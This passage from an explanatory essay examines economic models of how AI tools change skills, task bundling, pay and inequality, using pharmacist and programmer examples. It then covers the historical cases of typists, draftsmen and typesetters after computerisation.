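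Her payoff judgment, however, is now worth less. Learning enough to know what to do in 60% of the cases instead of half would have added $80 per case without AI, but it adds only $70 with it, because she has fewer correctly understood cases in which to apply what she learned. If the tool had raised her success rate to 90%, the same learning would have added $90. Agrawal and colleagues show that a tool makes payoff judgment more valuable only when the success rate is higher after people adjust their effort. The rate is higher in their medical example, but they can't show that it always will be.

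### Why inequality may fall and then rise

A person with poor implementation skill has the most to gain from a tool that does the implementing. In one version of the model by Agrawal and colleagues, with units that keep the numbers simple, the net benefit of an improvement is

M = s + T / s

where s is the person's implementation skill and T is the quality of the tool. T / s is the effort that the tool saves. Someone half as skilled would have needed twice the effort to do the same thing, so the tool saves her twice as much.

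A programmer might have an s of 1 and a 50% chance of noticing another improvement, while a pharmacist has an s of 0.5 and a 60% chance. As the tool improves, the value of what each can do alone changes as follows.

| Quality of the tool | Programmer | Pharmacist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 0.25 |

The inequality between the pharmacist and the programmer disappears, then returns with the pharmacist ahead. Early on, the tool mainly makes up for her lack of implementation skill. Later, the programmer's advantage in that skill matters so little that the pharmacist's slightly better eye for improvements decides the result. At the last step in the table, she no longer puts any effort into implementation, and the formula does not apply beyond that point.

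Inequality follows this path only if people initially differ enough in implementation skill. If they differ mainly in opportunity judgment, better tools increase inequality from the start. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that this explains why computers increased inequality, while most early studies of AI in the workplace found that less skilled workers gained the most. The explanation is reasonable, but they designed the model to reconcile these findings, so the findings don't test it.

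Two studies come closer to testing whether the remaining skill gains or loses value. Roldán-Monés gave some participants in a university debating competition access to an AI tool. The weaker debaters' arguments became clearer, while the stronger debaters improved in credibility, rhetoric and refutation. One can read clarity as implementation and the rest as judgment, though the experiment did not measure the two separately. Teodoridis studied how research changed after Microsoft's Kinect sensor made machine vision easily available. Specialists in machine vision published less, and generalists who could see uses for the technology benefited more. The Kinect could do much of the work for which other researchers had needed specialists, similar to how a coding agent can do work for which people had needed programmers.

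### What the models predict for the pharmacist and the programmer

Autor and Thompson argue that a coding agent's effect on a programmer's pay depends on whether writing code was the hardest part of the job. If it was, the agent opens the job to people who could never have written the code, and pay falls. If the hardest part was designing the system so that others could still change it ten years later, the agent takes over only the easier work, and pay rises. The same agent could therefore lower a junior programmer's pay and raise a senior engineer's at the same company.

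The pharmacist gets a new task, building the alert system. Autor and Thompson found that pay rose when occupations added tasks harder than their existing ones and tended to fall when they added easier ones. If a coding agent makes building the system easier than the rest of her work, the new task may do little for her pay.

The version of the model that Autor and Thompson present ranks all expertise on a single scale, so it suits a comparison between a pharmacist and a pharmacy assistant better than one between a pharmacist and a programmer. The pharmacist can't write the software and the programmer doesn't know at what potassium level digitalis becomes dangerous, so neither ranks above the other. Autor and Thompson note that their model could work with several kinds of expertise.

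In the model by Agrawal and colleagues, the programmer's skill at writing code loses value whether or not it was the hardest part of his job. The pharmacist's domain expertise includes both opportunity judgment and payoff judgment. She uses opportunity judgment to notice that nobody compares digitalis orders with potassium results, and this skill becomes more valuable as tools improve. Knowing that a potassium reading below 3.4 calls for a supplement takes payoff judgment, which may or may not gain value. A pharmacist who knows every drug interaction but never wonders why doctors ignore her alerts would get little from a coding agent.

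Programmers can have opportunity judgment too. The largest group of warnings at LDS Hospital depended on connecting the pharmacy's records to the laboratory's, and a programmer may well be the one who notices that this is possible. That programmer would then gain from the agent even though it writes code better than they do.

Agrawal and colleagues assume that people's pay reflects the value they produce, and they leave out competition from others who notice the same things. Autor and Thompson's model handles this better because scarcity determines pay, but it doesn't cover who comes up with the idea.

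Both models also require knowing which tasks AI will take over next. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) apply their framework to much more capable AI and warn that it is very hard to know which occupations will thrive.

### Two programmers with the same job

People in the same occupation are good at different things. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) models each worker as having a separate skill level for every task. Pay depends on the average of these skills, weighted by each task's share of the job. If AI takes over a task, that task's weight drops to zero and the remaining tasks take up the freed time.

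Suppose a programmer's job is 60% writing code and 40% working out with pharmacists what the code should do. Two programmers have this job. The coder is 50% better at writing code, and the talker is 50% better at dealing with pharmacists. Freund and Mann's average is a geometric one, so pay is proportional to

(coding skill)^0.6 × (skill with pharmacists)^0.4

If the lower level of each skill is 100 and the higher level is 150, the coder earns about 128 and the talker about 118. When AI takes over all the coding, only skill with pharmacists counts, so the coder's pay falls to 100 and the talker's rises to 150. The coder has lost 22% and the talker has gained 28%, although both had the same job title and the same exposure to AI. (These figures leave out any effect that is common to everyone in the occupation, such as a gain from cheaper code.)

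Nobody has direct measurements of how good people are at each part of their job, so Freund and Mann inferred this from an American survey that follows the same people through their careers. If someone has worked both as a software engineer and as an economist, her pay as an engineer indicates how well she codes, and her pay as an economist how well she writes. They grouped about 19,000 tasks into 38 kinds and used a language model to estimate how much time each occupation spends on each kind. One kind of task takes up more than half the time in only 2% of occupations, so almost every job would have other work left if AI took over its main task.

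Freund and Mann projected what would happen if language models automated the tasks most exposed to them, mainly information processing. Office workers who had chosen their jobs because they were good at processing information lose the most and tend to leave for other occupations. Those who are better at dealing with customers or coordinating others stay and earn more. The people who gain the most come in from other occupations. They had stayed out of office work because they were bad at the part that AI takes over.

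Average pay in the most exposed occupations rises in this projection largely because the people in them have changed. We should therefore be careful in interpreting the rise in accounting clerks' pay from $13.07 an hour in 1980 to $18.17 in 2018. Many of the clerks working in 2018 can't have been the same people as in 1980, and the figures don't track what happened to those who had been good at bookkeeping and little else.

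The projection may overstate the talker's raise. Freund and Mann assume that the price of what each occupation produces stays the same however many people enter it. If thousands of sociable people who can't code became programmers, hospitals would presumably pay less for each alert system, and the talker would lose some of his raise. Freund and Mann also assume that workers' skills never change, so the coder can't learn to deal with pharmacists.

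### When AI makes a task easier without taking it over

Althoff and Reichardt (2026) relax both assumptions in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* by letting prices adjust and people learn on the job. They also model what they call simplification, where AI lowers the skill a task requires but a person still does it. For example, a pharmacist who builds an alert system with a coding agent still has to direct the agent and test the result, but she needs to know much less about programming than she would without it.

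Simplification has the largest effect on inequality. In the paper's scenario of moderate AI progress, the ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th falls by 24%, and average pay rises by 28%. As with the inventory clerks, the occupations that gain the most workers are often those whose relative pay falls the most. Verbal skills lose the most value, while manual and mathematical skills keep much of theirs. Among university subjects, law and philosophy lose and engineering gains.

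These simulated results are sensitive to who uses AI. Less skilled workers have so far been slower to adopt it. When Althoff and Reichardt include the costs that seem to hold them back, inequality still falls by 15%, but average pay rises by 0.3% instead of 28%.

Agrawal and colleagues expect inequality to rise again once tools are good enough, whereas Althoff and Reichardt find that it falls even if AI progress is rapid. They probably differ mainly because Althoff and Reichardt describe workers by measured abilities such as verbal and mathematical skill. Althoff and Reichardt don't separately measure how well people notice what to improve, so their model can't show the effect that Agrawal and colleagues expect to eventually dominate.

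In Althoff and Reichardt's model, simplifying tasks also lowers average skill. Workers learn by doing tasks that are somewhat too hard for them, so they learn less when AI makes the tasks easier. For example, a pharmacist who can't program can start building alert systems with a coding agent, but she may still be unable to program after ten years of doing so.

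## Why do some pairs of skills separate while others stay in one job?

A pharmacist who builds alert systems with a coding agent does a job that used to take two people, even if she never learns to program. AI could also split the work, with the hospital paying her only to decide on the rules and buying the programming from an AI company. Which of these happens depends largely on how hard it is to pass work from one person to another.

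### What it costs to pass work on

A pharmacist who hands her rules to a programmer has to explain them, check what he built and ask for corrections. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) weighs this extra work against the expense of hiring one person who can do both parts. That person is expensive because the employer pays for both skills all day, although only one is in use at a time. A university, for example, pays a professor her full rate even while she wipes the board. Someone on a lower wage could do that, but finding and instructing them mid-lecture would cost more than it saved.

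Suppose pharmacy knowledge costs $60 an hour, programming knowledge costs $50, and a person with both costs $110. Deciding on a set of rules takes 10 hours and programming them takes 40. If two people share the work, the pharmacist spends another 20 hours explaining and correcting. With a coding agent, the only programming work left is testing the result, which takes 5 hours and requires a skill that costs $10 an hour.

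| | Cost with two people | Cost with one person |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $3,800 | $5,500 |
| Coding agent, 20 hours of explaining | $1,850 | $1,050 |
| Coding agent, 2 hours of explaining | $770 | $1,050 |

The agent makes it cheaper for the pharmacist to do everything herself. But if AI also cuts the explaining to 2 hours, perhaps by drafting the instructions for the tester, splitting the work becomes cheaper again. Demirer and colleagues therefore don't predict whether AI will make jobs broader or narrower.

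Whether two skills separate also depends on where one person hands the work to another. A pharmacist can easily pass on a rule like "warn if potassium is below 3.4", but it is much harder to pass on everything she knows about when two products with the same ingredient count as the same drug, as the mistaken alerts about eye drops showed.

### Weak and strong bundles

A job bundle is a set of tasks that one person performs because separating them would be costly. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) model a job with two tasks, one of which AI can do. AI can help a person who still provides the whole service, or do its task independently and leave the person with the other one.

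In a weak bundle, separating the tasks costs little, so AI takes over one of them and the job narrows. Employment then falls unless customers buy enough additional output to make up for the time saved. When the bundle is strong, separation costs too much, so the person keeps the whole job, does it better with AI, and keeps a larger share of what customers pay.

Briefly's *AI threatens jobs that can be 'unbundled'* lists what can keep tasks together in one job: one person must take legal responsibility for all of them, doing one task improves another, or all the tasks require the same background knowledge. Garicano gives examples in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*. An accountant signs an audit that banks and regulators rely on, and she answers for it if it is wrong. A customer who calls about a simple fault may turn out to have a much harder problem, so a company can't easily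 decide in advance which calls to give to AI. A customer service firm in Hangzhou has used a specialised AI model for two years and still needs people. A senior manager there said constantly switching between AI and people would cost too much.

Travel agents had a weaker bundle because customers could search for flights and book them online without losing much. Employment of travel agents in the United States is now more than 60% below its peak around 2000. The remaining agents moved to more expensive services such as planning luxury trips. Weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025, but these figures don't include the pay of agents who left the industry.

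Garicano and colleagues argue from a model, and examples like these don't test it, because it is easy to call a bundle strong after it has survived. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a summary of a talk he gave in July, acknowledges that there is little good research on which bundles will last.

A bundle can also weaken without AI getting any better at the tasks in it. Coy's *May Your Job Be Messy* recounts Garicano's example of a historian who specialises in 13 May 1775. No matter how much she knew, she would spend most of her time coordinating with the specialists in 12 May and 14 May. Coordinating with an AI system takes almost no time, so AI can make much narrower jobs practical. Garicano considers this a greater threat to workers than automation, because more people can do what is left of the job and its rents disappear. Unpredictable work does not protect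 people either if it is easy, so a kiosk may replace a receptionist even though every visitor wants something different.

### Why hospitals still hire radiologists

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI would displace radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. According to *Three Ways to Think About AI and Jobs*, the number of radiologists in the United States has since risen by 17%, and average pay has gone from about $350,000 to $570,000. Vacancy rates are near a record high. This has happened even though the software is available to hospitals. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, counts more than 870 radiology tools that American regulators have approved.

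Garicano argues that reading scans belongs to a strong bundle of tasks. Radiologists also talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases. A radiologist who has spoken to the patient and read the clinical record interprets the scan better than one who sees only the image. If a hospital bought scan reading separately from an AI system, someone would have to give the system that background and then take responsibility for its answer.

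The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Willison (2025), is more sceptical. As far as he can tell, nobody has identified a task at which radiologists beat AI, so perhaps it is wrong to think of jobs as bundles of tasks. He suspects that most people would say their own job doesn't break up into well-defined tasks, and that they believe only jobs they know less well do. This objection is a serious problem for forecasts that count the tasks AI can do, but less of one for Garicano and colleagues, because in their model a person can keep a task that AI does better if separating it from the rest of the job costs too much.

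Radiologists' pay is not strong evidence for the model, though. An ageing population needs more scans, and limited training places keep the number of radiologists from rising quickly, so pay might have risen as much without AI. Medical licensing also stops less expert people from entering the job, whereas the entry of less expert people lowered inventory clerks' pay. The case does show that AI can become very good at an occupation's best-known task without reducing employment or pay for at least a decade.

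### When the qualities of tasks multiply

A worker who keeps her job may also become more productive at the tasks that AI leaves her. In Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring model, the qualities of a job's tasks multiply, so one task done badly can ruin the whole product. The model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Suppose a worker divides her day equally between two tasks. The quality of each task equals the share of the day she spends on it, and her output is the product of the two qualities, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A machine takes over the first task and does it at quality 0.9. She can now spend the whole day on the second task, which raises its quality to 1 and output to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If she still spent only half the day on it, output would be 0.45, so the time the machine frees matters as much as the machine's own work.

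Even a machine that is worse than the worker can help. At a quality of 0.3, against her own 0.5, output still rises from 0.25 to 0.3. Imas gives the general condition. If the job has n tasks and machines of quality θ take over k of them, output rises when

θ^k × (1/(n − k))^(n − k) > (1/n)^n

With one machine, θ must exceed 0.25 when there are two tasks, but only about 0.039 when there are ten. That is lower than the 0.1 the worker herself achieved on each of the ten tasks.

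Higher output can raise her pay because the machine's work is worthless unless somebody does the second task. That changes when a machine can do the second task too. Gans notes in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that pay then becomes less predictable, because the worker may contribute more than before but her employer also has a better outside option. To illustrate this with the two bargaining rules described earlier, suppose the machines are free, the worker has no other job offer, and she and her employer would otherwise split the output equally.

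| | Output with her | Output without her | Her pay under Nash's rule | Her pay under the outside-option principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Machine for the first task | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Second machine, quality 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| Second machine, quality 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.045 | 0.09 |

A mediocre second machine may halve her pay or leave it unchanged, but she still earns more than she did before AI, whereas she earns less than she did before AI if the second machine is good.

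Employers also have more reason to automate a job's last task than its first. Imas imagines a task that costs $10 million to automate. The employer would save the workers' entire wages if that were their only remaining task, but would have to keep paying them if they still had 19 others. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers, who mostly drive, than about management consultants, whose jobs combine seven or eight tasks.

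People may also hold on to tasks that a machine could do because the practice makes them better at the rest. A radiologist who never reads routine scans may get worse at difficult ones. *Workflows and Automation* models this kind of learning and finds that automating the first few of a group of related tasks adds little or no output. Automating the others adds more, because people no longer need the practice.

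Gans and Goldfarb conclude that measures of AI exposure overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other in this way. Their conclusion follows from multiplying the qualities of the tasks together, so it applies only to jobs where one badly done task spoils the others. Building an alert system fits this description, because broken code makes the system useless even if its rules are perfect. A pharmacist's job doesn't fit as well, since a pharmacist who counts tablets slowly can still give excellent advice.

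### A safe job at the top

Employers can also respond to AI by moving tasks between jobs. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) assumes, like Autor and Thompson, that a job's pay depends on its most expert task. Giving easy tasks to a highly paid person wastes expensive time, but someone else would have to work out what has happened so far before taking them over. Employers draw the boundaries between jobs to balance the wasted pay against this extra work.

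Suppose a pharmacy assistant earns $25 an hour and spends four hours a day comparing drug orders with laboratory results, which costs the hospital $100. AI can now make the comparison with an hour of supervision. If the pharmacist supervises it, that hour costs $60. The assistant would need three hours, one to supervise the AI and two to find out what the pharmacist already knows about the patients, which would cost $75. The hospital therefore gives the task to the pharmacist, and the assistant loses four hours of work a day.

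If the AI system presented its results in a standard form that anyone could use, the assistant would need only the one hour, at a cost of $25, and would keep the task. In Gans's model, automation splits a job when the machine connects to other work in this standard way. It tends to widen the job when running the machine requires the jobholder's knowledge.

The knowledge that protects the most expert job can eliminate the less expert one beneath it. A senior engineer may be safe because only she understands the program well enough to direct a coding agent, and for the same reason, work done with the agent goes to her instead of to a junior programmer. Saying that "programmers" have a strong bundle would hide this difference between senior and junior jobs.

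AI can also move the boundaries between jobs without doing any of the tasks. If it summarises a patient's history so well that the assistant can catch up in ten minutes instead of two hours, the hospital may give her work that the pharmacist used to do. Gans finds that small technical changes can noticeably alter what people do at work while saving employers very little, because an employer whose arrangement is already close to the best one gains little by adjusting it.

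Before AI, a radiologist typically classified images and advised other doctors, while a technical specialist checked the quality of the systems. If AI classifies the images, Gans suggests, a hospital could ask the radiologist to oversee the AI as well as advise doctors, or it could hire a separate specialist for the oversight. Combining the two tasks rewards people who are fairly good at both, while separating them rewards people who are excellent at one. Gans shows that a study comparing occupations by AI exposure may overestimate or underestimate the effect on pay if it treats their tasks as fixed and so misses this kind of change.

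### Tasks that AI takes because of their neighbours

People may lose even a task they do better than AI. Demirer and colleagues divide work into a sequence of steps. AI can do several steps in a row, with a person checking only the last one. If the result is wrong, the AI tries again from the beginning.

Their numerical example has three steps. In the table they describe a pharmacist adding an alert, and the times are in minutes.

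| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the patient records | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Choose which patients to exempt | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Write the code | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If we consider each step separately, the pharmacist should do the first two and leave the code to AI. That plan takes 35.4 minutes of her time. If AI instead does all three steps and she checks only the code, each attempt takes her 4 minutes. AI gets all three steps right about 26% of the time, so she needs 3.9 attempts on average, or 15.6 minutes.

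The pharmacist is almost twice as fast as AI at choosing exemptions, yet she saves time by letting AI choose them. If she chose them herself, she would first have to spend 25 minutes either collecting the records or checking the ones AI had collected.

This assumes that the pharmacist can spot a mistake in the records or the exemptions by checking the finished code for four minutes. That may well be too short, since code with the wrong exemptions can still run without errors. If a thorough check took more than about nine minutes, she would do better to go back to handling the first two steps herself. Demirer and colleagues accept that longer sequences may take longer to check, but argue that AI will still take on extra steps as long as the additional checking takes less time than doing those steps separately.

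The order of the work also matters. In another of their examples, AI is fairly good at two of four steps. If the two are next to each other, AI does both and the total time falls from 28 to about 24. If a harder step separates them, the fastest arrangement uses no AI, although the steps are the same. Two occupations with equal AI exposure can therefore use very different amounts of AI.

This is the only model in this section that comes with statistical tests. Demirer and colleagues took lists of tasks for American occupations and asked a language model to put each list in order. They used records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to identify the tasks that people do with AI. Those tasks appeared next to each other more often than chance would produce, but the average run of consecutive AI tasks was only 1.45 tasks long. Among similar tasks in different occupations, a task was 4 to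 5 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the one just before or after it did. That is a sizeable difference, because people used AI for only 13% of all tasks. Whether a task two places away involved AI made no clear difference.

Demirer and colleagues also examined 525 groups of business processes whose order practitioners had recorded. People used AI for fewer of the steps suited to it when those steps were more scattered. The same test found no clear effect across occupations, perhaps because the language model's guesses about the order of steps were too rough. All of these results are correlations, and none tests the predictions about how employers redraw jobs, which Demirer and colleagues think it is too early to test.

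### What clients now ask for together

Freelance work may show such changes sooner, because clients can choose a new combination of tasks for every project. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, compares job postings in which clients ask for AI skills, AI tools or improvements to AI output with all other postings. The AI-related postings contain only slightly more tasks (3.35 on average, against 3.19), but 8.4% of their task pairs were rare before generative AI, compared with 2.4% in other postings. The individual tasks were mostly familiar, though clients had seldom asked for them together. One such project might combine building a chatbot with connecting it to a company's existing software.

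Job advertisements in China provide similar evidence. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) finds that they increasingly list technical tasks alongside coordination, documentation and compliance. It also warns that employers may just be adding stock phrases without changing the jobs.

Freelancers on these broader projects get more work, but their hourly pay is barely higher. Among postings in the same category and month, Chin and colleagues find that fixed budgets are about 52% higher for AI-related projects. On hourly contracts, freelancers work about 41% more hours in the first 90 days, while the advertised hourly rate is only about 1.5% higher. Clients who want AI may simply have larger projects, so the comparison doesn't show how AI changed any particular job. Still, the small difference in hourly rates is little evidence that freelancers who can combine these tasks are scarce enough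 to charge much more for their time.

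## What happened to typists, draftsmen and typesetters?

Clients have been asking freelancers for these new combinations of tasks for only a few years, so it is too early to tell who will end up with the work or the money. Typing, technical drawing and typesetting have much longer histories. In all three, one person decided what went on the page and another produced it, until computers let the first person do both. Programming looked set to go the same way several times, but it didn't.

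### Typists and managers

Before the typewriter, the fastest way to record speech was shorthand. A trained stenographer could write 100 words a minute, compared with about 30 in ordinary handwriting, but learning shorthand took months, and only people who knew it could read the notes. According to Forked Lightning's *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work*, a good typist could also reach 100 words a minute, and anyone could read the result.

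Typists and secretaries made up less than 0.5% of American workers in 1900 and 3% in 1950. The typewriter made writing faster without reducing the number of people who wrote for a living, because businesses began to keep records of meetings, phone calls and sales that had not been worth writing out by hand. Managers also rarely typed for themselves. A manager dictated a memo, and a secretary took it down in shorthand, typed it, copied it, sent out the copies and filed one.

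The personal computer had the opposite effect. Office support jobs, which include secretaries, financial clerks and other back-office staff, fell from 12.7% of American employment in 1980 to 6.8% in 2022. Secretaries' share of the workforce has fallen back to about its 1920 level. With a computer, people could correct a document without retyping it, copy it for almost nothing and find it again without a filing clerk.

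Some of the secretary's work passed to other office workers rather than to computers. In *The case of the disappearing secretary*, Manthorpe describes how his mother, a secretary, went on maternity leave in 1982 and came back to find that the bosses had started typing for themselves. Office workers now also format their own documents, arrange their own meetings, book their own travel and file their own expenses.

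Managers probably gained little from this. Suppose a manager earns $60 an hour and a secretary $20. If he spends 10 minutes dictating and signing a letter and she spends 20 minutes typing and filing it, the letter costs the firm $16.67. If he writes it himself on a computer in 15 minutes, it costs $15. The firm saves $1.67, but he spends five more minutes on each letter. He can't use his typing to argue for a raise, because every other manager has learned to type too.

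Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, distinguishes automation from this kind of change, in which work moves from one person to another. An airline's ticket kiosk, for example, moves work from the ticket agent to the passenger and may increase the total amount of work. A firm can still save money if it no longer pays a typist to wait between letters.

Managers became more numerous. In the American government's household survey, there were 2.8 executives and managers for every secretary in 1983 and 6.5 in 1998. If each manager needs less support, employing another one costs less, so firms may have hired more of them. They may also just have given more people the title.

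Better evidence comes from Eliza Forsythe and Marcus Dillender, who analysed over 8 million job advertisements from 2007 and 2010 to 2016. According to the University of Illinois, they found that employment grew faster in places where firms brought more technology into office support jobs. The growth came mainly in the white-collar jobs that office staff support. So managers and professionals seem to have gained jobs as a group, but this doesn't show whether individual workers earned more.

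### What the remaining secretaries did

Forsythe and Dillender also found that firms that added technology employed fewer office support workers but asked new hires for more experience, more education and stronger cognitive skills. Wages for these workers grew faster, probably partly because more of the jobs now go to graduates. One or two people now do the work of a room of secretaries, and they may also handle accounts or personnel matters.

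Manthorpe cites a British report from 1996 that found secretaries typed less but had to meet higher standards of quality and accuracy. Many worked for whole teams instead of one boss, and had to decide whose work came first. Other tasks disappeared because they were no longer worth doing. For example, managers stopped wanting word-for-word minutes once they had to take the notes themselves.

Typists had much less other work to fall back on. The United States had about 250,000 typists and word processors around 2000 and has about 45,000 now. By comparison, it had nearly 1.8 million secretaries and administrative assistants in 2023. Typing was almost all of a typist's job, whereas a secretary also kept the diary and decided which callers got through. Manthorpe notes that keeping the diary could give a secretary real influence. It took a manager longer to learn whom to put off, and how, than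 to learn to type.

Some support work moved closer to the expert's own field. Between 1983 and 1998, the number of American lawyers rose by half, but the number of legal assistants, who research cases and prepare documents under a lawyer's supervision, nearly tripled. Bessen points out that their number kept growing even after software began searching documents for evidence, which had been part of their job.

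How people fared after losing their jobs depended on what other work they could do. When telephone companies automated their switchboards between 1910 and 1940, young women who might have become operators became typists and secretaries instead, so Forked Lightning concludes that later generations were not harmed. Manthorpe's mother, a secretary at a company that leased computers, moved into sales as the business boomed. She was much happier there, but not every secretary had such a good alternative.

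### What forecasters expected in the 1980s

Clerical employment in the United States kept growing through the 1970s, despite predictions in the 1960s that computers would eliminate office jobs, according to *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt, 1986). Clerical workers, a broad group that includes bank tellers and teachers' aides, rose from just under a tenth of American employment in 1940 to a fifth in 1980. Their number fell in 1982 for the first time in about 25 years, but the economy was in a deep recession, so it was hard to know whether computers were the cause.

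Many experts were therefore sceptical. A 1986 National Academies report, quoted by Manthorpe, found that computers had displaced few secretaries and predicted little displacement in future, because the work was varied and depended heavily on personal relations. *Occupational employment projections through 1995* (Silvestri, Lukasiewicz and Einstein, 1983), a government forecast, predicted that word processors would slow growth in typists' jobs and that computer-aided design would severely limit growth in drafters' jobs. The table compares its middle forecast with later figures from the household survey.

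| Occupation | Forecast change, 1982–1995 | Actual change, 1983–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Secretaries | +29% | −25% |
| Typists | +16% | −36% |
| Drafters | +5% | −16% |
| Engineers | +49% | +31% |
| Programmers | +77% | +38% |
| Systems analysts | +85% | +433% |
| All occupations | +25% | +30% |

The comparison is rough because the years don't match and the forecasters used a different count of jobs. It also can't start before 1983, because the survey changed its categories that year. For example, only about three quarters of the people who would have counted as economists under the old system still did under the new one (Mellor, 1985). But these problems are too small to explain why the forecast for secretaries was wrong by more than 50 percentage points.

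The forecasters had identified the right technologies, but they seem to have thought of the word processor mainly as a way for each typist to produce more, and to have overlooked that managers might use it themselves. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985) proposed that office employment would depend largely on whether demand for information grew faster than productivity. This is sensible but incomplete, because demand for documents could rise a great deal without creating any work for typists if the people who wanted the documents typed them themselves.

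### Draftsmen and engineers

Draftsmen, now usually called drafters, turn the rough sketches and calculations of engineers and architects into exact technical drawings. They used to do this with pencils, compasses and protractors. At first, computer-aided design (CAD) was a better drawing board for them. It let them store a drawing, change it quickly and send it straight to a machine that made the part.

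*Drafters*, an older guide to the occupation, shows that CAD use was nearly universal by 2006. It predicted that demand for less skilled drafters would fall as the software became easier to use, because other technical staff could then make simple drawings themselves. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Drafters* confirms that engineers and architects now do many tasks that drafters used to do.

There were about 302,000 drafters in the United States in 1982, 253,000 in 2006 and 192,000 in 2024. In the household survey, there were about six engineers for every drafter in 1983 and nine in 1998. The number of engineers grew at the same rate as total employment over those years, so the ratio rose because engineers employed fewer people to draw for them.

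The decline was very uneven after 2006.

| Drafters | Jobs in 2006 | Jobs in 2024 | Change in jobs | Median pay in 2006 | Median pay in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architectural and civil | 116,000 | 110,500 | −5% | $41,960 | $64,280 |
| Mechanical | 78,000 | 42,900 | −45% | $43,700 | $68,510 |
| Electrical and electronics | 35,000 | 21,600 | −38% | $46,830 | $73,720 |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that architectural and civil drafters do more of their work early in the design process. It expects their number to grow slightly by 2034 while the other two groups keep shrinking. Architectural drafters also add details to plans from their own knowledge of building methods, a kind of domain expertise. But that expertise may not be the main reason they kept their jobs. Many mechanical drafters worked in manufacturing, where employment was growing slowly or falling anyway. CAD files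 are also easy to send abroad, so American drafters had to compete with drafters in other countries as well as with engineers in their own offices.

Median pay rose by 53% to 57% in the three groups, about as much as consumer prices over the same period. Real pay may still have fallen for the drafters who stayed, because if the less skilled ones left, the median should have risen faster than prices even if nobody got a real raise. Still, drafters' median pay of $65,380 in 2024 was about a third higher than the median for all American workers.

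Engineers earn much more than draftsmen. In 2024 the median pay was $102,320 for mechanical engineers and $99,590 for civil engineers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But engineers also have longer training and more responsibility, so the gap does not show that they gained from taking over the drawing. Employers expect all engineers to do their own drawing, much as they expect managers to type their own letters, so it is unlikely to earn an engineer anything extra.

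Some drafters moved in the other direction. *Drafters* reports that they were beginning to do work that had belonged to engineers and architects. It expected this to increase demand for them, which is partly why it forecast 268,000 drafters by 2016. The number fell instead, so at most a minority can have escaped this way.

### Typesetters and graphic designers

Until the 1980s, a graphic designer drew the layout of a page and sent it to typesetters and compositors, who set the type and pasted up the page. The designer marked corrections, and they redid the page. Desktop publishing software let the designer move a headline and see the result at once. Bessen uses this case to show how a computer can replace one occupation by making another more productive. Designers who used the software took over the typesetters' work, so there are now fewer typesetters and more graphic designers.

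Much of the advantage came from designers and typesetters no longer having to pass the page back and forth. Suppose a typesetter takes an hour to make a set of corrections, and the designer doesn't see the page until the next morning. Five rounds of corrections take five hours of work but most of a week. A designer who works half as fast as the typesetter can finish in ten hours, or a little over a working day, so she has a reason to use the software even if it saves no labour.

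Silvestri and colleagues expected the number of typesetters to fall by only 7%, from 104,000 in 1982 to 97,000 in 1995. As with typists, it was easier to foresee that the equipment would improve than that people in other occupations would use it.

Bessen tested whether the same thing happened more widely, using data on American occupations from 1980 to 2013. An occupation with average computer use grew about 1.7% a year faster than one without computers, which adds up to 18% over a decade. But an occupation grew more slowly the more the other workers in its industry used computers. Subtracting this effect reduces the gain to 0.45% a year, or less than 5% over a decade, so about three quarters of the gain came at the expense of other occupations in the same industry. Employment shifted from low-paid to well-paid occupations.

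These are correlations, and firms may have bought computers first for the occupations they were already planning to expand. The share of workers who use a computer is also a rough measure of how much of their work the computer does. But the pattern matches the history of typesetting well, and it explains how computers could greatly harm particular occupations while leaving total employment almost unchanged.

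Bessen also found that computer use was associated with greater pay inequality within occupations. It can account for 45% of the growth since 1990 in the gap between the best-paid tenth of American workers and the median. He attributes this to the difficulty of learning new skills, which only some people in each occupation acquire. A designer who mastered page layout early could offer clients a finished page when most of her colleagues could offer only a drawing, which gave her more bargaining power until they caught up.

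Newspaper typesetters had a chance to bargain before their work disappeared. In 1974, a decade before desktop publishing, the typographers' union in New York agreed to let the *Times* and the *Daily News* introduce computerised typesetting. In return, the papers guaranteed lifetime jobs to the printers they already employed. Until the new equipment was running, the papers had nobody else to set the type, and a strike would have cost them money every day because they couldn't sell old editions later. The printers would have had much less bargaining power once the equipment was running. The agreement did not require the papers to replace printers who retired.

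### Why programmers did not go the same way

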